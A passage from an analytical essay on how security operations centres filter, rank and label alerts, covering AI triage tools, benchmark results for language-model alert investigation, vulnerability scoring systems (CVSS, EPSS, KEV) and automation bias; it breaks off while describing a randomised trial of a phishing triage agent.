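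Filtering still helps the SOC catch more attacks. With the strict filter, its analysts find eight attacks a day. If the SOC chose the loose setting without hiring anyone, and its analysts read 100 of the 299 alerts at random, they would find three. With no filter, they would find one. When there are too many alerts to read, which ones get read depends on when they arrive or which analyst is least tired, and nobody can inspect or adjust that selection. In the survey by Prophet Security, which has an obvious interest in the results, organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident.

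### Automatic closing

Several current products investigate each alert before deciding whether a person needs to see it. Elastic calls its version AlertZero. In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), Mike Nichols, Elastic's general manager of security, compares today's analysts to detectives who spend their days writing traffic tickets, and says the goal is a queue containing only validated, legitimate attacks.

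Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes a more modest outcome, in which new alerts will keep arriving and some will still need a person. In its design, when a chosen rule produces an alert, the software gathers related alerts, how often the rule has fired before, and how earlier cases ended. A language model then classifies the alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive, with a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a written reason. The software can close false positives that score high enough. Another component groups the remaining alerts into accounts of possible attacks, searches the raw logs for more evidence, and passes the result to an analyst.

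In November 2026, Elastic added a technical preview of "AI Workers" that investigate alerts and propose responses (Daws, *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*, 2026). Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* describes a similar service that classifies alerts before analysts review them.

In such a system, the tool does most of the validating. If it closes the accountant's alert by mistake, the analysts' queue looks the same as if the accountant had really been travelling. Elastic seems aware of this danger, and advises customers to start with notes only, compare the verdicts with their analysts' judgment, turn on automatic closing one rule at a time, and watch missed attacks more closely than the length of the queue. To find missed attacks, someone has to read a sample of the closed alerts.

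Elastic's pages give different defaults for automatic closing. *Journey to AlertZero* describes it as "disabled until you turn it on", but the product documentation, *Alert analysis workflow*, lists it as on by default for false positives with a confidence of 0.85 or more. The two pages may describe different releases. Either way, the feature acts only on rules to which a customer has attached it, but a manager who had read only the first page could attach it to fifty rules expecting only notes, and have alerts closed automatically.

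Customers choose which language model does the classifying, and two models that both report 0.85 could be wrong at very different rates. An organisation can't know how many attacks the setting will miss until someone has measured this for the chosen model on that organisation's alerts.

*Articles by Maggie Musquez* (Musquez, 2026), a series of posts by an automation engineer at Elastic, describes AI agents in the company's SOC whose verdicts at first matched the analysts' closing reasons about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries. The team then gave the agents the instructions that engineers had written for each rule, personnel data such as whether the user was about to leave the company, and the analysts' closing reasons from the previous 30 days. Agreement rose to 92% with no change of model. Musquez reports in a later post that the SOC was letting AI close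 12% of cases on its own.

The impressive improvement supports the point that judging an alert takes local knowledge. But we can learn little about missed attacks from the 92% agreement, because most alerts are harmless and agreeing on those is enough to produce a high figure. Analysts also see the tool's verdict before they choose a closing reason, and a button marked "Close Case: AI Correct" fills in the closing notes, so some of the agreement may come from analysts following the tool. The agents are also instructed to treat past closing reasons as true, so they can repeat the analysts' mistakes.

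### How accurately models close alerts

Two benchmarks from 2026 count both missed threats and false alarms. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH, which approximates the work of a tier 1 analyst. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. The model received one alert at a time, searched the SIEM for the information it needed, and then dismissed or escalated the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

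The team first tried five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest method, a single pass with up to three searches, did best. The worst method had the model write questions to check its own answer. This checking turned 132 correct decisions into errors and corrected 25 wrong ones.

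Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. In one of the five methods, where each search result guides the next step, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. A search can return nothing because nothing happened or because the model searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Four of the five methods also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again.

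Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these tendencies. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides whether to close or escalate the alert, requiring stronger evidence to close it. With the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

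The debate between agents may not be the main reason the system catches most attacks. In a test on 300 of the alerts, the investigating agent working alone caught the same share of attack alerts as the full system, about 93%, though with five false alarms instead of one. That agent is told in its prompt that missing an attack is substantially worse than escalating a harmless alert. Because this judgment is written as a sentence rather than set as a numeric threshold, a manager can at least read and dispute it.

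The other benchmark gives the model an easier task. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which includes 135 network alerts, 55 real and 80 false. Each alert comes with a recording of the relevant traffic, so the model doesn't have to work out where to look. The models tested were also newer.

| Benchmark | System | Attack alerts dismissed | Harmless alerts escalated |
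|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | GPT-4.1, single pass | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 |
| ALERT-BENCH | GPT-4.1, checking its own answer | 158 of 225 | 69 of 1,022 |
| ALERT-BENCH | GPT-4.1 in AIDA | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 |
| SIABench | GPT-5 | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 |
| SIABench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 of 55 | 7 of 80 |
| SIABench | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 of 55 | 12 of 80 |
| SIABench | GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 55 | 34 of 80 |

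Jajodia and colleagues rank GPT-5 first because it had the highest accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally. By the earlier arithmetic, a SOC that loses far more from missing an attack than from reading a false alarm might prefer Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which missed one attack alert, two fewer than GPT-5, and raised seven false alarms. That difference could easily be chance, but even with a larger test, a SOC would still have to decide which error to count more heavily.

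With AIDA's error rates, the system in the running example would send analysts nearly all of the 10 attacks and about 12 harmless alerts, few enough to read in a morning. The single-pass method would send them 6 attacks and 1 harmless alert. A manager who judged tools by the queue would prefer the single-pass method because its queue would be shorter and have almost no false alarms, but it would close the other 4 attacks each day.

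These projections are rough. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH and 41% in SIABench's triage set, but only 1% in the running example and far less at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied. All but five of ALERT-BENCH's attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. An analyst who sees any of the alerts from an attack may find the rest, so missing 40% of them doesn't necessarily mean missing the attack. But AIDA also missed one of the two alerts in which the attacker gained higher privileges on a machine, which matters more than missing another scan.

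The choice of model also makes a large difference. AIDA did as well on the 300 alerts with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught about 9% of attack alerts. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better than any in the table.

The cost of AI investigation may change the threshold problem more than its accuracy does. AIDA with GPT-4.1 cost about 11 cents an alert, so investigating all 1,000 alerts would cost about $110 a day, less than two hours of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. A SOC that can afford this no longer has to choose how many alerts to investigate, but it still has to decide how much evidence is enough to close one.

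### A filter with published criteria

Security teams also have to choose which flaws in their own software to deal with, and many rely on a public filter that changed on 15 April 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which lists known software flaws. Each flaw has a public identifier called a CVE. NIST used to aim to analyse all of them, adding details such as a severity score from 0 to 10 and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) announced that it would now give priority to flaws that meet certain criteria. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* sets out three groups:

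- flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have actually used, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains (NIST aims to analyse these within one business day);
- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data.

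NIST still lists every other flaw in the database, but labels it "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment" (enrichment is NIST's analysis). NIST also moved its backlog of unanalysed flaws from before 1 March 2026 into the unscheduled category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has supplied one, and it re-analyses a changed entry only if it knows the change materially affects its analysis.

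NIST uses these criteria because it receives more flaws than it can analyse. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. It acknowledges that the criteria may miss some flaws with a high potential impact. Anyone can email the database's staff to ask for an analysis of a particular flaw, and NIST will review the request and schedule the work as resources allow.

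The change affects people who have never visited the database. Suppose a company's scanner lists only flaws that score 7 or more. A flaw with no score won't appear, however dangerous it is. If the scanner sorts by score instead, the flaw may appear at the bottom. A missing product list can be worse, because automated tools use those lists to match flaws to an organisation's systems. A tool with no other source might never link a new flaw to the payroll server that has it.

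Some unscheduled flaws still have scores. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), these entries will rely mainly on scores and details from others. But about 10,000 flaws from 2025 still had no score when NIST made its announcement, according to data from the security company VulnCheck cited by The Hacker News (2026). Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck credited NIST with setting clear public expectations, but said that many flaws now have no clear path to analysis for organisations that depend on NIST alone.

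NIST made a value judgment here too. It acknowledges that a flaw outside the three groups may do significant harm to the systems that have it, but gives priority to flaws that pose a systemic risk. A foreign hospital with specialised software might reasonably rank flaws differently, but it can read the criteria, see the label on the flaw, ask for an analysis and look for another source in the meantime. The manager responsible for the accountant's login can do none of this if a SOC's filter drops everything that scores below 70 and nobody has written down why.

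NIST publishes its thresholds, but a SOC has a good reason to keep its own from outsiders, since an attacker who knew them could try to stay below them. That reason doesn't apply to the overseer who has to answer for what the filter drops.

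## Ranking the queue

With the loose threshold, analysts who read 100 of the 299 alerts at random would find only about three of the nine attacks, while a good ranking could put nearly all nine among the first 100. If analysts stop at place 100 every day, they miss the alert at place 101 just as they would if a filter had dropped it, even though the ranking deletes nothing.

### Building a priority score

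Ranking alerts means comparing ones that have little in common, such as a near-certain infection on a test server and a possible theft of payroll data. A tool can do this by giving each alert a score that combines four estimates. Likelihood is the chance that the alert comes from a real attack. Asset value is how much the organisation depends on the affected system or account. Harm is the damage the attack would do if nobody acted, which can be small even on a valuable system. Urgency is how fast the damage grows while the alert waits.

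Suppose software rates three alerts from 0 to 100 on each estimate.

| Alert | Likelihood | Asset value | Harm | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware on a test server | 90 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| The accountant's 03:12 login | 40 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| An engineer who has resigned is copying design files | 30 | 90 | 80 | 40 |

The software then multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results.

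| Weights for likelihood, value, harm and urgency | Malware | Login | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 61 | 53 | 48 |
| 25% each | 38 | 65 | 60 |
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 10% | 32 | 62 | 69 |

Each set of weights puts a different alert first, although the ratings stay the same. Weights that favour likelihood suit a SOC that mainly wants to avoid false alarms, while weights that favour harm suit one that fears a single large loss. Investigations sometimes reveal which alerts were real, so a SOC can use past cases to help correct the likelihood ratings, but not to determine whether harm should count for 10% or 40%.

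Adding up ratings can also give absurd results. A routine message from the payroll server with no chance of being an attack, but rated 100 on everything else, would score 75 with equal weights and go to the top of the queue. Ranking by expected harm, which is the likelihood of an attack times the loss it would cause, avoids this. If there is a 30% chance that the engineer is stealing designs worth $100,000, the expected harm is $30,000. If there is a 40% chance that the accountant's login will lead to a loss of $20,000, it is $8,000, so the engineer's copying ranks higher.

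Urgency can reverse this order. Suppose the engineer is copying files slowly, so another day's delay adds only $2,000 to the loss, while a thief using the accountant's account could take $10,000 overnight. A day's delay then costs $600 on average for the copying and $4,000 for the login. A SOC that will get to both alerts by tomorrow should read the login alert first, but one that never goes back to yesterday's alerts should start with the copying, because an alert it skips today will never be read.

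Real products use more elaborate versions. In *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026), Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues at the vendor Sola Security describe a score that ranks assets such as servers and accounts. The score first measures how exposed an asset is, partly by counting the routes an attacker could take to it. With p routes, this part of the score is 1 − e^(−p/τ), where τ sets how quickly extra routes stop mattering. If τ is 2, one route gives 0.39, three give 0.78 and twenty give almost 1. The software then adjusts the exposure for the asset's importance, but limits the adjustment so that importance alone can't push a barely exposed asset to the top.

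The importance ratings come from tables that give a production system 1.0 for its environment and a development system 0.3. The tables also rate what a break-in could affect, with revenue at 1.0, a customer data platform at 0.7 and internal operations at 0.4. These ratings are reasonable, though a data-protection regulator might well put customer data above revenue. The team tested the score on 131,625 resources to see whether it responded to its inputs as intended. This is a useful check on the software, but it can't show whether attackers target the highest-ranked assets.

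### One set of weights for many customers

Microsoft Defender, a security product, ranks incidents (groups of related alerts) by a score. Tens of thousands of customer organisations use this ranking feature. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026), written by three Microsoft employees, describes how the score works. The software breaks each incident into components, such as the detection rule that fired, the attack technique and whether a critical machine is involved, and gives rarer components more points. A component that appeared in n of N past incidents gets log((N+1)/(n+1)) points, so one found in one incident in 10,000 gets about four times as many points as one found in one in ten. Repeats of the same component add points too, but fewer each time.

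The past incidents come from many customers, so other companies' incidents affect the order of each company's queue. A badly written rule can attach rare labels to harmless events, so rarity alone isn't a good guide to danger. Microsoft's researchers therefore multiply the points for each component by a number between 0.1 and 2, mostly to reduce the points for components they consider noise.

These multipliers bring Microsoft's ranking closer to experts' judgement. Security experts who couldn't see any of the rankings picked the most urgent incidents in the queues of 1,000 organisations. Microsoft's method put 79.3% of the experts' top ten in its own top ten without the multipliers, and 92.8% with them. Sorting by severity captured 52.1%, and sorting by time 13.7%.

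Microsoft has not published the table of multipliers, which it regards as proprietary. Analysts can see which components raised an incident's score, and all 17 customers surveyed said this helped them understand it. But an overseer can't look up why Microsoft doubled the points for one component and cut those for another. Microsoft had also built and tested a way for customers to adjust the weights, but had not switched it on. The experts applied one set of criteria to all 1,000 organisations, so their agreement with the ranking doesn't show that the same weights suit both a hospital and a bank.

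### Three ways to rank software flaws

The effect of the scoring method is easier to study in rankings of software flaws, because the scores are public and researchers can later see which flaws attackers used.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) sets out the formulas. In version 3, an assessor records how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to help. Each answer has a fixed number, and exploitability is the product of these four numbers and 8.22. Impact depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. For most flaws, the score is exploitability plus impact, capped at 10. If anyone can exploit a flaw over the internet without a password or a user's help, and it causes the maximum damage, it gets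 about 3.89 for exploitability and 5.87 for impact, for a score of 9.8 after rounding.

This calculation doesn't include whether anyone has ever attacked the flaw. *Vulnerability Metrics*, the National Vulnerability Database's guide, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The standard has optional metrics for current threats and for an organisation's own circumstances, but the database supplies only the basic score. According to the guide, last updated in June 2024, database staff assume the worst when details are missing, so a flaw with no published details gets 10 and a scanner that sorts by score would put it at the top.

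The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates it daily from data such as published attack code and observed attacks. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS, reports a 23% improvement over version 4 in *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the agency lists a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Failed attacks count as exploitation, but scanning for the flaw or publishing demonstration code doesn't. A flaw under attack can therefore be missing from the list because it has no clear remedy. *GitHub Engagement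 Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) points out that the catalogue also doesn't rank the flaws it lists.

Consider three invented flaws:

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a document converter that few companies use | 9.8 | 0.4% | No |
| In a webmail server, with attack code published yesterday | 8.1 | 72% | No |
| In a remote-access gateway that a ransomware gang is attacking | 6.5 | 35% | Yes |

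CVSS ranks the converter first, then the webmail server, then the gateway. EPSS ranks the webmail server first, then the gateway, then the converter. KEV puts the gateway first and leaves the other two tied. A SANS diary entry makes a similar comparison and argues that a dormant 9.8 vulnerability in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. That is usually right, but the converter's vulnerability is a greater concern for a company whose payroll system depends on the converter, and none of the three measures accounts for that dependence.

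Scoring systems also disagree on real flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, and only five flaws made all four top-100 lists, as Hellsten and colleagues describe. The study also found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in KEV had an EPSS score above 50% at any point before they were listed, and that 22.4% had no EPSS score by then. This is a serious problem for a team that patches only flaws scored above 50%. It is weaker evidence against using EPSS to rank flaws, since a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation can still rank above nearly all others.

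Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested the rankings as a team with limited time would use them. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5%, or 1,919 flaws, under each method. Over the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of the flaws to KEV. The EPSS list included 16 of these and the CVSS list 5, with 2 on both lists. The other 21 were on neither. KEV is an incomplete record of attacks, and the test used version 4 of EPSS, so the exact figures may not hold today.

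The CVSS list also depended heavily on its tie-breaking rule, which few people would think of as a policy. So many flaws share a score of 9.8 that the score alone settled only 241 of the 1,919 places. The other 1,678 went to the oldest of the tied flaws. With a different rule, the list could have caught as few as 3 of the 40 flaws or as many as 9. For flaws from early 2026, the same rule filled every tied place with flaws published by 11 February, so a 9.8 flaw from 11 March that later entered KEV could not make the list. The same thing can happen in a SOC that sorts alerts by severity. If 300 alerts are marked "high", analysts can read only 100, and the software breaks ties by arrival time, then which 100 they read depends on when the alerts arrived.

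A flaw's ranking can also depend on who supplies its score. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published on 19 December 2025 that was on both lists after a week, with a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider. By day 30, its score was 8.8 in the database's own assessment, and it had fallen off the CVSS list. Over the same period, its EPSS score rose from 3.5% to 63.8%. CISA added it to KEV in March.

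CISA itself has moved away from severity. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that a June 2026 directive ended the requirement for US federal agencies to use CVSS in setting priorities. Deadlines now depend on whether the system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The most dangerous combinations have a three-day deadline, and agencies must also check whether an intruder is already inside. Agencies can defer some low-risk flaws until a system's next major upgrade. Like a set of weights, these rules contain value judgments, but anyone can read them.

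### Equal recall, different defences

Suppose a SOC is choosing between two ways to rank its alerts. Each puts 8 of the day's 10 attacks among the 100 alerts that analysts read.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords and common malware | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Ransomware intrusions | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Insider thefts | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 8% | 8% |

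Ordinary choices of weights could produce this difference. Ranking A might give most points to attack tools and suspicious network addresses, and so miss an employee who steals files from their usual desk with a valid password. If Ranking B instead gives most points to unusual access to valuable data, it might miss a ransomware gang that is still exploring from an unimportant laptop.

Recall, precision and accuracy are identical for the two rankings because these measures count every attack equally. A larger test would only make the tie more certain. To choose between the rankings, the SOC has to decide how much harm it does to miss each kind of attack. Suppose a hospital estimates that reading an alert in time saves an average of $50,000 for a ransomware intrusion and $5,000 for any other attack. Of the $140,000 in preventable losses from the ten attacks, ranking A would prevent $130,000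 (93%) and ranking B $40,000 (29%). A drug developer might estimate the savings at $50,000 for an insider theft, $10,000 for a ransomware intrusion and $5,000 for any other attack. With those estimates, ranking A would prevent 33% of the preventable losses and ranking B 87%.

So the hospital should buy A and the drug developer B, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise 80% recall for both. The vendor may not know which kinds of attack its ranking favours, especially if its test data included few insider thefts. Buyers could see the difference by asking for recall by type of attack, provided the test included enough attacks of each type.

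Putting a price on each attack still requires a value judgment. If an employee sells patients' records, much of the harm falls on the patients, and a hospital that counts only its own losses will rank the theft too low. The SOC may also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because ransomware gangs announce themselves by demanding money, while an insider theft may never be discovered. A manager who adjusts the weights after each known failure would tend to move towards ranking A, regardless of the true losses.

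Martinuz and Ceravolo's comparison of flaw rankings shows the same pattern on a small scale. Of the 11 flaws from the first three months of 2026 that later entered KEV, CVSS picked 4 and EPSS picked 3, but only 2 flaws were on both lists. With so few cases, the difference between 4 and 3 is not a good reason to choose one method over the other, but a team could reasonably ask which flaws each one missed.

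### Why fixed grades mislead

A score can also be wrong because the software assigns it before taking the surroundings into account. In *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (October 2026), Goldberg and Engelberg, two researchers at Sola Security, studied this problem using 9,967 findings from two commercial products in eight organisations' live cloud environments. A finding is a report that a cloud resource breaks a security rule, for instance by accepting connections from any address. The products had graded all of these findings HIGH. Sola Security's AI agent investigated each finding and changed the grade of 75.1% of them, moving 58.5% down and 16.6% up.

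The original grades were a poor guide because they depended only on which rule had flagged the finding. Across a wider set of 99,073 findings, each of 599 rules gave all its findings the same grade. A firewall setting that admits traffic from any address is dangerous on a server that faces the internet, but it matters much less if the only systems behind it are internal ones that outsiders can't reach. The agent lowered such a case to MEDIUM. It most often lowered a grade because the resource wasn't attached to anything.

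Better general rules wouldn't have solved this. For 62 of the 138 rules, the agent raised some findings and lowered others, and for 57 of those it did both within a single environment. About half of the agent's verdicts depended on facts from outside the flagged resource, such as what the resource was connected to or what another security product had recorded about it.

The agent needs more evidence to raise a grade than to lower it. To lower a grade, it must observe one fact that offsets the specific danger. To raise one, it must find evidence that the problem is worse than usual in this environment and check that no firewall or other protection stands in the way. Otherwise, the grade stays the same. A search that returns nothing doesn't count as evidence of safety, which guards against the error the models made in Tsegai and colleagues' tests.

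This policy reduces false alarms at the top of the queue but increases the risk of ranking a real threat too low. AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, takes the more cautious approach of requiring stronger evidence to close an alert. The two policies don't directly conflict, because lowering a grade is less final than closing an alert. But if the queue is long enough, a finding lowered to MEDIUM may wait months for review.

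Part of the downward shift may come from this policy and not from the environments. The choice of findings also matters, since a HIGH finding can rise only one grade, to CRITICAL, but can fall to MEDIUM, LOW or informational. The study didn't include findings that began as MEDIUM or LOW, so it doesn't show how many of those should have ranked higher. Those are probably the more important cases for a SOC worried about missed attacks.

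Goldberg and Engelberg tested the agent's deciding facts against the live system where they could, and 99.4% were correct. Counting every finding they couldn't check as an error lowers the figure to 81.8%. The checks covered one of the two products and five types of resource. They included only facts the agent had relied on, and the study didn't measure how often the agent missed a fact that should have decided the case. For example, if an agent correctly reported that a server has no public address but overlooked a supplier's connection that lets an outsider in, the check would confirm the fact even though the lower grade was wrong.

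The researchers had no records of later attacks either, so they couldn't test whether attackers were more likely to exploit the findings that the agent had raised, and it is still unknown whether the new order helps catch more attacks. They were also testing their own employer's system. The finding that one rule can deserve different grades in different places is still convincing, because it rests on concrete facts about the resources.

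### How rank affects attention

Rank matters most at the cut-off, but the order within the 100 alerts analysts read can matter too. Suppose analysts recognise 95% of the attacks among the first 50 alerts and, as they tire, 80% of those among the last 50. If six of the eight attacks in the 100 are in the first half, analysts will recognise 7.3 of them on average, but only 6.7 if two are. That difference is small compared with missing every attack ranked below 100th.

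There is little direct evidence on fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring it as the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift, but the main study they cite on such declines recorded analysts' own impressions. They also report that analysts who face a steady stream of false alarms skim by severity and rely too much on the tool's scores. A tired analyst may therefore rely on the ranking most when an independent check would be most useful.

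Finding one problem can also make people miss the next. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search". In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays, and radiologists became worse at detecting other abnormalities in the same images. The closest parallel in a SOC is a single incident with two causes. An analyst who finds ordinary malware on a laptop may close the case without noticing that a second intruder is using the same machine. A queue of separate alerts is less similar because the analyst starts a new search with each alert, but a conspicuous attack at the top can still use up the time the analyst needed for the rest.

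Experiments with search engines show that people give weight to position itself. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked students' eyes while they used Google, and secretly reversed the order of some results. The students favoured the links near the top even when those were less relevant. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, and found that biased rankings could shift their preferences by 20% or more. Both results probably overstate the effect on analysts reading their daily 100 alerts, because a person using a search engine can stop at the first satisfactory answer, while an analyst has a duty to keep going and knows more about how to judge each item. The experiments apply better to an analyst who has time for only part of the list.

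Microsoft Defender users kept the default ranking of incidents in 97.4% of the 354,403 sessions that Freitas and colleagues examined across 4,266 organisations. This could mean that the ranking is good, or that people rarely change a default. The team also compared its method's top ten incidents with the top ten by severity. Where the two lists differed, analysts were 56.3% more likely to open the details of the incidents that Microsoft's method had chosen. But the analysts were working with Microsoft's ranking at the time, so those incidents were also higher in the queue, and Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that position affects the result. Separating the effect of position from the quality of the ranking would take an experiment like the one with Google, in which some incidents change places at random.

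Drawing attention to one thing can reduce attention to others. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull asked people to find military targets hidden in a simulated landscape, with a display that pointed to some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones. Yeh and Wickens found the same pattern in *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality* (2001), and both effects shrank when the cues became less reliable.

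In these experiments, people searched a single scene for a short time, with cues that marked a place in it. Analysts work through an alert queue, a list of text, for hours, so the size of the effect may be quite different. The findings apply most closely to analysts who also search the logs on their own initiative. If ranking A reliably shows them ransomware, they may spend less time looking for the insider thefts that it never shows them, and a better ranking could make this worse.

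## Labelling and describing each alert

Suppose the ranking puts the accountant's 03:12 login 40th, so an analyst will open it. Before any log entries, the analyst sees the tool's description of the alert, which might include the verdict "benign", a confidence of 0.91, the status "no action needed" and a short summary attributing the login to a business trip. The analyst can still read the unaltered log entries, but with 100 alerts to clear in a shift, they have about five minutes for each and will rarely assess the login from the logs alone.

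### How a label colours the evidence

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or judgment a person sees. An analyst who sees "0.91 benign" and then notices that the login came from an unfamiliar browser might lower the estimate to 0.8. If the same analyst had noticed the browser first, they might have started at 0.4. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on AI suggestions when they had less time to decide, and analysts in a SOC are usually short of time.

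Framing is the effect of wording when the facts stay the same. A tool could describe a group of logins as "97% harmless" or as "one theft in every 33", and both would be accurate. The second wording makes it easier to see that a team that gets 33 such alerts a day should expect about one theft a day.

A summary also has to leave things out. Suppose that at 03:20 someone used the accountant's account to create a rule forwarding all incoming mail to an outside address. A summary that mentions the accountant's flight booking but not the forwarding rule can still mislead the analyst, even if every sentence in it is true. Such an omission is harder to correct than a misleading number because the analyst sees no claim to question.

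*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a SOC that had an AI companion gather evidence from several systems and draft the report, while the analyst made the decision. Two researchers working in the SOC used the companion first, until they were comfortable closing tickets based on its output. Experienced analysts then used it voluntarily for four months. The team had told them to treat the output as support for a decision, not as an authoritative judgment. Dividing the work this way was sensible, since gathering evidence was the repetitive part. But an analyst who decides from the draft alone will miss any evidence the companion failed to fetch. Tsegai and colleagues found that in many of the cases where their models missed an attack, the search was incomplete.

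### Confidence figures and status words

A confidence figure describes a group of alerts, though it appears to describe only the one on the screen. A model is calibrated if, among all the alerts to which it assigns a 90% chance of being benign, about 90% are benign. Suppose a model receives only the title "login from new country" and a severity level, and 97% of such alerts are harmless because the sales staff travel constantly. The model can assign a 97% chance of being benign to a login by an accountant who has never travelled for work and still be perfectly calibrated.

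The difference matters more now that several companies sell models that return a choice and a probability but no text. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026), an article by the security vendor Intezer, gives an example of how a SOC might use one. The software closes an alert if the probability that it is benign is above 0.97, escalates it if the probability is below 0.6, and sends anything in between to an analyst. Intezer is enthusiastic about such models but warns that a calibrated guess is only as good as the information the model receives.

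Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers, marks an alert "mitigated" to show that it has removed something harmful. An analyst who sees that label has a reason to stop reading. Intezer reports that in 2025 it scanned the live memory of computers behind 82,000 alerts and found active infections on about 2,600 machines, 51% of which the EDR software had already marked as mitigated.

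Intezer sells the kind of investigation that found these infections, so this is a vendor's figure about the value of its own product. The figure is the share of infected machines that had the "mitigated" label, which was about 1,300 machines. The article doesn't say how many scanned alerts had the label in total, so we can't tell how often it was wrong. If 50,000 alerts had it, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, but if 5,000 did, more than a quarter were. In either case, a team that skipped every "mitigated" alert would have missed half the infections in this data.

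### Two errors with one cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias has led people in aviation and monitoring work to act on incorrect advice from automated systems and to overlook problems that the systems failed to flag. Similarly, an analyst might lock the accountant's account because of a wrong "malicious" verdict, or never look at the login because no tool raised an alert.

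A wrong "benign" verdict has elements of both, because the analyst follows bad advice and misses an attack as a result. Analysts see this verdict most often, since most alerts are harmless and tools label most of them so, and its errors do the most harm.

According to the same report, the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. Figures from cockpits are therefore a poor guide to its size in a SOC, but there is now an experiment with security analysts.

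### A randomised trial with 167 analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that judges emails that employees report as possible phishing, meaning fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords or install malware. The agent gives each email a verdict and a short written explanation. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 participants were professional analysts from outside the company.

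Each analyst judged 25 emails, one at a time, as malicious or not, and could not go back. For every email, they had screenshots, the text, the links and safe copies of attachments. Those who took part in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy. A correct answer counted for four points if the email was malicious and one point if it was harmless, because missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups.

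| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the tool judged malicious came first | Verdict, explanation and accuracy figures |
| Blind | 59 | Same as the Aware group | Nothing, and no mention of AI |

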